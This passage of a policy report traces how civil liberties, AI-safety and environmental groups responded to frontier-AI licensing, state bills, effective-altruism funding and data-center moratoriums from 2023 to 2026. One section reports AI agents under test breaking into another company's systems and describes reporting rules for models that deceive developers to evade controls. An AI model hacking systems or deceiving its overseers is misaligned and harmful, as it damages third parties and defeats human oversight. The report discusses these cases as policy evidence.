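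This time more than 50 organizations registered support, including Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Public Interest Privacy Center, several parents' and children's groups, California's labor federation, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which in 2023 had asked the FTC to halt GPT releases. Oakland Privacy had moved from conditional to full support, but the bill's text had changed a great deal, so the group may not have changed its mind about licensing. EFF registered neither support nor opposition, although the bill now met several of its objections. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

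New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act covers risks such as help with biological weapons and automated crime. Accountable Tech (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, supported it alongside youth activists. Legislators amended it in early 2026, which brought it "neatly into alignment with California", according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *The new frontier*. In both states, a law on frontier models passed only in a form that lets companies release models without anyone's approval.

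### Present harms and the federal bill

EFF also argued in 2024 that a focus on long-term catastrophe "unfortunately pulls attention away" from harms that AI was already causing. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that a legislature can pass laws on both, and that the same groups can defend them. Some groups did raise both concerns together. In May 2025, EPIC joined Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and more than 140 other organizations in a letter against a Republican plan to ban state AI laws (EPIC 2025). The groups warned that the ban would leave people exposed to discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks". The Senate voted 99 to 1 that year to drop a ten-year ban.

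In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that put the two concerns in conflict. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, their Great American AI Act would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that would oversee frontier companies. The office would license private auditors to examine the companies. The bill would also bar most state regulation of AI developers.

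AI safety groups favored the bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI analyzed only catastrophic risk and set aside other sections as important but mostly irrelevant to it. A group that worked on discrimination would have judged the bill largely by its effect on state protections. The ACLU warned that states could lose privacy rules, antidiscrimination requirements and AI safety laws. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, said faulty AI could keep people out of jobs and housing or even put them in jail, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). On 18 June more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*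 (2026).

This bill is better evidence for EFF's point than anything in 2024, because it offered stronger federal oversight of frontier models at the expense of protection from present harms. But the bill's sponsors created that trade, and licensing does not require it, since Congress could add federal audits and leave state law alone. The ACLU's list also shows that civil liberties groups were defending the states' right to pass frontier laws, even though the ACLU itself had not registered support for SB 53.

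### The limits they accept

The international groups are willing to call for outright bans. Access Now, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on a use of AI in their 2021 letter on biometric surveillance, and Amnesty and Human Rights Watch also want a treaty prohibiting some autonomous weapons. Both bans cover things that governments or armies do to people. A license for frontier models would apply mainly to companies and researchers, before anyone had used the model.

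EFF told California's senators that assessing a system's risks "is good practice and should be standard", but it objected to criminal penalties for developers whose predictions turned out wrong. It wants public notice and comment when agencies buy automated systems. In June 2026, EFF (2026) opposed another California bill, AB 412, which would have added a disclosure duty. EPIC is readier to see government regulate companies. In March 2026, it attacked the Trump administration's proposals for a national AI law as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" (*White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, 2026). EFF and EPIC often oppose the same bill, but EPIC usually objects that government would do too little, while EFF also fears what officials would do with the power.

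### After the agent attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had co-signed the 2024 letter about open models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. EFF had argued in 2024 that developers cannot control what people do with a model after release, but OpenAI had not yet released these agents and no outside user was involved. Because the attack happened during a test, a release license might not have covered it.

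SB 53 might not have covered it either. The law requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had a wider definition. It gave a company 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. EFF had criticized an earlier wording of this clause as vague.

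The ACLU, EPIC and EFF all issued their statements on the 2026 bills before the attack, so those statements cannot show whether it changed anyone's view of licensing. The organizations that signed the September call for a moratorium, some of which work on press freedom and human rights, asked for a much stricter limit than licensing. The attack weakened the older civil liberties groups' argument that the danger lies mainly in how people use a model, but it did not weaken their objections to customer records and official discretion.

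## Effective altruism funding and distrust between groups, 2022–2026

EFF warned that licensing would favor the richest AI companies. In 2023 other critics added that Open Philanthropy, a donor closely aligned with the effective altruism movement, was paying many of the people who promoted licensing in Washington, and that it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Distrust of that money could help explain why established NGOs kept away from demands for limits on frontier AI, although the money is much better documented than its effect on these NGOs.

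### A movement and its largest donor

Effective altruists try to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. The movement took shape in Silicon Valley and Oxford in the 2010s, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). It first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare, but many followers later turned to dangers that could end humanity, including advanced AI.

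Many of them were persuaded by longtermism, the view that people who may live in the far future matter as much as people alive now. If a trillion people might yet be born, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. That is ten times the 100,000 lives that Open Philanthropy says its global health grants have saved. But nobody can measure the number of future people or the change in risk. People can also fear AI without being longtermists, since the same reduction would save about 8,000 people alive today on average.

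Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first grants for AI safety to 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program that students were running on the side. That program, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. People who entered the field this way may share some of the donor's assumptions without anyone asking them to.

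Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than three times what Human Rights Watch spent in the year to June 2024.

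Some of the best-known organizations in the debate did not rely on this donor. The table draws on Matsakis and on Bordelon's (2023) Politico investigation of Open Philanthropy, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Future of Life Institute figures come from a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* and from PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The last row comes from the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

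| Organization | Role | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | Policy research | $97 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and 2021, almost all its money |
| RAND | Large, long-established think tank | $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Organized the 2023 statement on extinction | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 |
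| Future of Life Institute | Organized the pause letter | $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2015; about $4.2 million in 2021 from the Musk Foundation, its largest listed donor that year |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Policy group | Its founder's own money in 2023 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and policy research | Anonymous donors in technology and finance in 2023 |
| PauseAI US | Campaigns for a pause | $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute, announced in 2026 |

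An established NGO that wanted to support a pause in 2023 would therefore have dealt mainly with a group that had received little money from Open Philanthropy, but it would have had to accept the group's funding from Elon Musk.

### FTX and the Washington fellows

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest backers and soon faced fraud charges. The same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause two months later in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. He had warned that Open Philanthropy would fund a smaller share of proposals because it had more to choose from. With a rival donor gone, the field probably came to depend on Open Philanthropy even more.

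The scandal also hurt the movement's reputation. Daniel Colson, who had helped lead an effort to start effective altruism groups at every college, founded the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 and tried to distance himself from the movement. If a former leader found the association awkward, a human rights group with no ties to the movement had even less reason to risk it.

On 13 October 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

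A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert. That was only partly fair, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website, though a visitor to a Senate office would not have known who ultimately paid them.

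Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said that the program valued ideological diversity. Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science places fellows in Congress.

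### Ethics and safety researchers

Academics who study the dangers of AI had already split into two camps. AI safety researchers study how to keep very capable systems under control, and many of them fear human extinction. AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do, such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by their use of terms typical of each field, and mapped which authors had written together. In 83.1 percent of the collaborations, both authors were in the same camp. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields.

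About half of the authors on the map had used terms from both fields, so the camps differed more in their collaborators than in their topics. Roytburg and Miller trace the split partly to two complaints. Ethics researchers say speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Safety researchers say an engineer cannot build a model to meet a demand as general as "justice".

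The pause letter made the quarrel public. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that the letter promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

On 31 March 2023 Mitchell and her coauthors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, published a reply to the letter through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they accused the signatories of exaggerating what the systems could do and of ignoring exploited workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted companies to disclose their training data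 and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, including immigrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further, tracing the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. The acronym TESCREAL stands for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among those who want to build AGI, and that these people talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

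A forecast of danger can be right whatever the history of the idea behind it. A virologist's warning, for example, would be just as sound if eugenicists had once funded the laboratory. But an organization that represents racial minorities or disabled people can hardly ignore the charge when choosing partners.

The two sides were closer on limits than their language suggests. DAIR and pause supporters both denied that companies had to keep racing to build larger models. Gebru and Torres urged researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people could test for safety. If every company followed that advice, it would constrain them for much longer than a six-month pause. An NGO could therefore have demanded a halt because of data theft or working conditions without mentioning extinction.

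### Whether the money shapes positions

In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million to study AI risk, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay's founder. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to Congress. So did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded.

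These dates do not show that the grants bought the recommendations. Matheny was already a prominent effective altruist, and RAND said its rules kept funders from influencing its analysis. Open Philanthropy more likely chose people who already shared its concerns.

Choosing this way can still change what legislators hear. Suppose ten experts put catastrophic risk first and ninety put present harms first. If one donor pays for eight of the ten to work in Washington, and other donors pay for only eight of the ninety, Congress will hear from eight on each side. A view held by a tenth of the experts will then seem to be held by half, even though none of them has changed their mind.

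The donor's preferences also affect which groups get no money. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said his team found other donors for such work and that the real shortage was of promising proposals. A commenter replied that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz could cost an applicant a grant. Muehlhauser said the 95 percent figure was wrong, especially for his own team.

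Muehlhauser also posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticized AI companies. The list shows that grantees could criticize the companies and still be funded, but not how many kept quiet. It mistakenly included two journalists whose publication had never received Open Philanthropy money, an error Muehlhauser corrected.

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which asked Congress for strong safety laws, including licensing. He wrote that the center could not raise money from traditional donors, and it later closed. His case fits the suspicion that big donors avoid the most demanding advocates, although they may instead have doubted how he ran the center. Open Philanthropy's money clearly affected which policies had paid advocates, but there is little evidence that it changed what those advocates believed.

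### Ties to AI companies

Effective altruism's ties to AI companies are well established. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he ran policy grants. Matheny of RAND had just become a trustee of a body that Anthropic had set up, though RAND described him as financially disinterested. Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

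Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy, so he would not gain personally, but a halt to frontier AI could still reduce the money he has to give away.

Critics and defenders disagreed about whom licensing would help. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared EFF's worry that only a few companies could cope with it. Levine thought it would burden those companies and spare smaller ones that built less dangerous systems. As with SB 1047, the answer depends on where the threshold is set. Among the companies, OpenAI's Sam Altman favored licensing, but Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

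Open Philanthropy's defenders can also point out that established NGOs depend on a few wealthy donors, as Human Rights Watch did after George Soros's $100 million gift. This is a reply to the charge of dependence, but not to the charge of conflicts of interest, which arise when a donor owns part of the industry that an advocate wants to regulate. That problem may grow, because Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to create new donors and is encouraging employees of frontier companies to start safety projects with Coefficient's funding.

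### Whether established NGOs refused to cooperate

There is little direct evidence that established NGOs turned down partnerships because of this money. Stretton objected to the fellowships, but neither he nor anyone else Bordelon quoted described a refused invitation. DAIR rejected the pause letter in a detailed reply, but it is a research institute founded in 2021, and it objected mainly to longtermism and hype.

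The closest evidence is a separate briefing that Public Citizen, the ACLU, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held on Capitol Hill in late September 2023, about the threat existing AI systems pose to civil rights. Bordelon presents it as part of a slowly forming rival network. But groups that work on civil rights would probably have held such a briefing regardless of who was funding the other side.

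Such refusals, like rejected pitches, rarely leave a public record. Staff may also say that a subject is outside their mandate to avoid insulting a possible partner's donors. Minutes or emails in which staff discussed the money would be better evidence, as would interviews like those Carpenter held with disarmament campaigners in 2009.

In March 2026, a teachers' union and an actors' union endorsed a declaration alongside the Future of Life Institute, in a year when Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI safety to nearly triple. This is indirect evidence that the money was not the main obstacle to cooperation, since cooperation should otherwise have become rarer as that spending grew. Distrust of donors was not enough to prevent joint work, at least for unions. But the institute had its own sources of money, so the unions' choice does not show that they would have worked as readily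 with one of Coefficient Giving's main grantees.

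## Dedicated AI organizations and their search for allies, 2023–2026

Most people who wanted limits on frontier AI founded their own organizations rather than trying to persuade established NGOs to take up the cause, as academics seeking robot arms control had once tried with Human Rights Watch. Several of these new groups then sought older allies. By spring 2026 a few unions and consumer groups had endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, but the best-known human rights, environmental and civil liberties groups had not.

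### The new organizations

Five dedicated AI organizations recur in the debate, and the table covers the three whose size is best documented. Its figures come from Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), and PauseAI and Joseph Miller of its British branch.

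| Organization | Start | Staff and money | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | More than 35 full-time staff; spent $46.2 million in 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |
| ControlAI | October 2023 | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025; wants $50 million a year | An international prohibition on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Dutch foundation, February 2024 | British branch costs about £100,000 a year | A pause, by treaty |

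Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded and leads, asked for licensing alongside the Future of Life Institute in 2023, when it was called Encode Justice. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by chief executive Brendan Steinhauser, makes the most immediate demand of the five groups, as a plaintiff in the November 2026 suit to freeze development at five companies.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave $26.7 million to other charities and spent about $19.5 million on its own work. It raised little money that year and covered the gap from an endowment, which comes from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor by far. Elon Musk paid for its first grant program, but the institute now refuses money from his AI company, from any other company trying to build AGI, and from governments. An older group that distrusted Coefficient Giving because its main donor has a stake in Anthropic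 would have less reason to object to the institute's funding.

### A statement for individuals, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities among the signatories that day. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Companies had ignored the institute's 2023 request for a pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) pointed out, and the additional signatures gave them no new reason to comply.

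Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (which its website now dates to March 2026), names only individuals as signatories, so a director could sign without asking her board and her organization would stay at step 0.

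Some signatories had ties to established NGOs. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, wrote that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity", and asked for AI that serves dignity and justice. A human rights group could have made the same case in its own name. Ekō, an online group that campaigns against corporate misconduct, came closest by running the same petition and contributing 5,000 of the signatures.

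The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since 36 percent had not endorsed the institute's position. An NGO that repeated his figure could have damaged its reputation for accuracy.

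### A declaration for organizations, March 2026

The institute and its partners developed the Pro-Human AI Declaration differently. According to Hardin, participants wrote it over several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Most of its 33 principles concern matters other than frontier models, such as children's safety, monopolies, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content.

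Two of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* are limits on frontier AI. One repeats the October demand almost word for word. The other would require an independent body to review any highly autonomous system that people might be unable to control before anyone develops it, and would give that body the power to prohibit it. This is close to a training license. Any established NGO that endorsed the declaration therefore reached step 2 on the scale of adoption, six months before the call for a global moratorium.

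By May 2026 the list of endorsing organizations had about 300 entries, some of them repeats. Supporters can sign up through the website, and a travel agency, several musicians and a river club had done so. The first 48 entries are mostly advocacy groups. The table sorts them by their main work, with some guesswork for the smaller ones.

| Main work | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 17 | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI |
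| Other technology and online safety | 9 | Center for Humane Technology, Tech Oversight Project |
| Consumer protection, democracy and progressive politics | 8 | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Education Fund |
| Families and children | 4 | Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE! |
| Religion | 3 | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Labor | 3 | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
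| Other | 4 | The B Team |

More than a third of these groups work mainly on AI, and unions and consumer groups are the most prominent of the rest. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the ACLU, EFF, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club are not on the full list. A few small environmental groups, including the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, appear far down the list.

Nobody has explained these absences publicly, and some of the groups may never have been invited. The declaration's length could account for some of them. If an organization had a 2 percent chance of finding any given principle unacceptable, independently of the others, its chance of accepting all 33 would be only about 51 percent. EFF would probably have objected to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, since it had objected to criminal penalties in California's SB 1047. The Project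 Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that some provisions on liability would need more work.

The other endorsers may also have mattered. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck are listed as individual endorsers, and a civil rights group in several disputes with the Trump administration might not want to appear beside them. The organizers evidently thought a left-right coalition would impress legislators more than it would put off activists.

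A long list of principles also gives more kinds of groups a reason to join. A teachers' union has an interest in the provisions on children and jobs, so its endorsement is weak evidence of what it thinks about superintelligence. In the organizers' own March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe.

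### Informing politicians or pressing them

Miotti and colleagues, who run ControlAI, have made the most detailed case for building a new organization. They think the main obstacle to a prohibition is ignorance, because most politicians they meet have never heard that leading AI scientists fear human extinction, and an honest conversation is often enough to win them over. Since almost nobody wants to die, they expect much less organized opposition than campaigns on abortion or marijuana face.

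They also write that if everyone who asks for a prohibition belongs to "a specific, small faction", politicians will ignore the faction or even purge it. This is a strong argument for recruiting established NGOs, but ControlAI has mostly approached legislators, journalists and the public. It would extend its outreach to NGOs outside AI only if it had more money, and even on $50 million a year, a single team would handle journalists, NGOs, religious leaders and other public figures. PauseAI gives alliances a higher priority in its plans and mentions artists, worried parents, climate activists and unions as possible partners.

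A commenter on the post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected to its plan in terms of "mistake vs conflict theory". Mistake theory attributes bad policy to error, which better information can correct, while conflict theory attributes it to opposing interests. A small group of good explainers could succeed alone if the first theory is right, but under the second, advocates need allies with political leverage, such as a union whose members vote. The trade associations that fought SB 1047 had read the bill closely, so more information would not have changed their position. ControlAI's view that the obstacle is ignorance applies better to legislators who have never considered the subject than to the companies that lobby them.

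### Cost and speed

Persuading an established NGO costs AI advocates much less than building an equivalent organization, because the NGO already has offices, lawyers and a press team. Miotti and colleagues think $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10 percent chance of winning an international prohibition, and $500 million about 30 percent. They admit that these figures are mostly gut feelings. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that each of the first ten percentage points costs $5 million a year, and each of the next twenty costs $22.5 million. An ally that brings its own members and staff should therefore look more attractive as a campaign grows.

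The older organization would still need funding for the work, and its donors have often restricted their money to other subjects. The Future of Life Institute could offer a grant, since it gives away more than half of what it spends. But an NGO that took up the demand after receiving the grant would face the suspicion that already surrounds AI safety funding.

New groups can start quickly. ControlAI's only employee in Canada had no policy experience, yet briefed 89 legislators in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings. Human Rights Watch spent years deciding to take up killer robots, but dozens of organizations soon followed it. ControlAI has to win over supporters one meeting at a time, and none of them is likely to bring in as many others as Human Rights Watch did.

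### Credibility with governments

A new group can evidently get legislators' attention without a famous partner. ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 legislators and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. More than 110 British legislators, about half of those it briefed, went on to support its campaign, and its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. One supporter proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security.

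These are the organization's own figures, and legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who decline. The statement that the British supporters signed is also milder than ControlAI's demand. It calls on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but does not mention a prohibition, so a minister who introduced mandatory testing could claim to have satisfied it.

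ControlAI's public following seems to have mattered less than its meetings. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits their emails with only about five to ten of its parliamentary supporters. An established NGO with a large membership might win more supporters this way, because its members already write to politicians on other subjects. It would be less persuasive on technical questions, where Human Rights Watch has no particular standing, unlike a Turing Award winner such as Yoshua Bengio.

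### Control over the demand

ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction from AI. It counts staff time spent on job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons as a failure. Miotti and colleagues cite environmentalism as a warning, arguing that the movement welcomed anyone who felt warmly about the environment, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups, and ended up opposing nuclear power and carbon capture, which would have helped with climate change.

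An established NGO that took up limits on frontier AI would almost certainly change the message. It would look for violations of rights or consumer law, and it might care more about workers and surveillance than about extinction. The campaign against nuclear weapons, which the physicians' group IPPNW conceived, changed in a similar way after it began in Vienna in April 2007. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that the early campaign used the language of the older peace movement. Activists at a 2007 rally in Melbourne chanted "Peace Not War", and the campaign criticized nuclear deterrence as unreliable in its materials.

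In 2010 the nuclear coalition began to present nuclear weapons mainly as a humanitarian problem, as campaigners had done with landmines. Members of the cluster munitions coalition, whose own treaty was now in force, began to join. Early in 2012 the nuclear coalition chose a new steering committee and a new director. The newcomers, who had worked together on earlier bans, included Norwegian People's Aid, PAX and Article 36. By Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's measure, the newcomers on the committee became more central to the network than the physicians.

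The physicians lost much of their influence over the argument, but the coalition kept their goal and won its treaty. This suggests that AI advocates could let a human rights group explain the danger in its own way without giving up their goal.

The nuclear coalition could win its treaty without the countries that own the weapons and hope that stigma would restrain them. ControlAI, however, fears that a single developer could kill everyone, so a prohibition that left out the United States or China would be nearly worthless unless the other countries were strong enough to stop the absent one. Persuading a hundred smaller governments would not be enough, so ControlAI has more reason than the physicians had to insist that governments understand its particular fear.

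### Staying power

Money is the most obvious weakness of the smaller AI groups. PauseAI is turning its national branches into separate legal entities that raise their own funds. Its international organization had paid all the British branch's costs but could do so only until mid-2026, and when Miller wrote, the branch had no funding arranged after that. The Center for AI Policy had already closed. The Future of Life Institute is far more secure, though it depends heavily on one gift. Human Rights Watch has worked on killer robots since 2012, through several years of deficits.

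An older organization's support can also be shallow. By 2017, two founding members of the killer robots campaign were putting most of their effort into other weapons. A dedicated group can't shift its effort that way because it has no other subject. It can run out of money, but while it lasts, someone will be working full time on the demand.

Article 36 combined the two approaches. Its founders set up on their own so they could choose their issues freely, but they already knew the people at Human Rights Watch who would later lead the campaign against killer robots. ControlAI calls its staff "remarkably junior" and takes their results as proof that others could repeat its method. The method works for briefing legislators, who will usually listen to a stranger for half an hour, but it is less useful for building alliances, which in disarmament grew out of years of shared work.

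At least one experienced campaigner has moved toward the AI groups. Beatrice Fihn, who became director of the nuclear ban coalition in 2013, signed both the October 2025 statement and the March 2026 declaration. She also founded Lex International, which works for a treaty on killer robots. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right that campaigners bring their old partners along when they take up a new subject, the AI groups might do more to interest Human Rights Watch by hiring a few people with her background than by publishing another open letter.

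## Environmental groups and data center moratoriums, 2024–2026

Greenpeace and the Sierra Club did not endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. But three months before it appeared, Greenpeace's American branch had joined more than 230 organizations in asking Congress to stop the construction of data centers, where companies train and run AI models. The groups were mainly worried about electricity, water and pollution, so it is debatable whether their demand counts as a limit on frontier AI.

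### Who called for a halt

In July 2024, Friends of the Earth called for an immediate stop to new data center connections in Ireland until the government had a stronger policy, according to The Irish Times' *Friends of the Earth calls for temporary ban on new data centres* (2024). Data centers were using 21 percent of Ireland's electricity, compared with a European average of 2 percent, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Why we need a moratorium on Data Centres* (2024).

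In the United States, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers in October 2025, probably before any other national organization. On 8 December it sent Congress a letter supported by more than 230 groups, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Its *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) lists Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US among the signatories, but not the Sierra Club.

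A second letter, on 11 June 2026, had more than 520 signatories. The same day, a national coalition began work to support local, state and federal campaigns, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On the scale of adoption, Food & Water Watch had reached step 4 on data centers, while a group that only signed its letters was at step 2.

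Greenpeace Australia Pacific (2026) called in May for a moratorium on data center approvals, and Greenpeace International started a petition for a freeze on new "mega data centres". Greenpeace UK and several Friends of the Earth branches supported a campaign in which more than 100 organizations in 15 European countries planned protests for 6 and 7 November, according to TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026).

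The Sierra Club was more cautious. In Maryland, the Sierra Club (2024) called the industry an opportunity for economic growth and welcomed a discussion of how to regulate it. In Michigan, the Sierra Club (2026) wanted a temporary halt until legislators agreed on a statewide plan, and its Kansas chapter joined a similar call that September. The national organization still favored responsible growth. It had helped win rules in five states, including some that make data centers cover their own costs, according to the Sierra Club's *Data Centers*.

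Chapters deal with particular projects, while the national office also has to bargain with regulators and companies that would refuse a complete halt. Stroup and Wong's theory that prominent groups moderate their demands to keep the support of several audiences would fit this pattern, though the national office may simply think data centers can be clean enough.

### Why data centers suit these groups

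A data center has a fixed location, an identifiable owner, and water and power bills, so residents can see who is causing the harm. By Keck and Sikkink's criteria, that makes a cause easier to campaign on. The owner also usually needs permits, which environmental groups have long experience contesting. The Sierra Club could testify to Michigan legislators about a project in Saline Township, whereas companies train models without a public hearing.

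Opponents could win individual cases quickly. In San Marcos, Texas, the city council blocked a proposed data center by five votes to two after more than 100 people commented on it, according to Greenpeace. The Sierra Club reported that three environmental groups sued the developers of two other Texas campuses in September 2026, claiming that their gas-fired power plants lacked required permits and pollution controls.

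Campaigners could also quantify the harm. Food & Water Watch estimated that AI data centers could use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, enough for more than 28 million American households, and 720 billion gallons of water for cooling. These are the group's own projections, but critics can check them against meter readings, which is not possible with a forecast of human extinction.

Existing alliances helped too. At least 17 signatories of the December letter have names that refer to fracking, gas, pipelines or nuclear power. Data centers gave these groups a new reason to continue old fights, because about 37 percent of the gas plant capacity proposed over two years was for data centers and AI, according to researchers cited in McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*.

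### Pauses and votes in 2026

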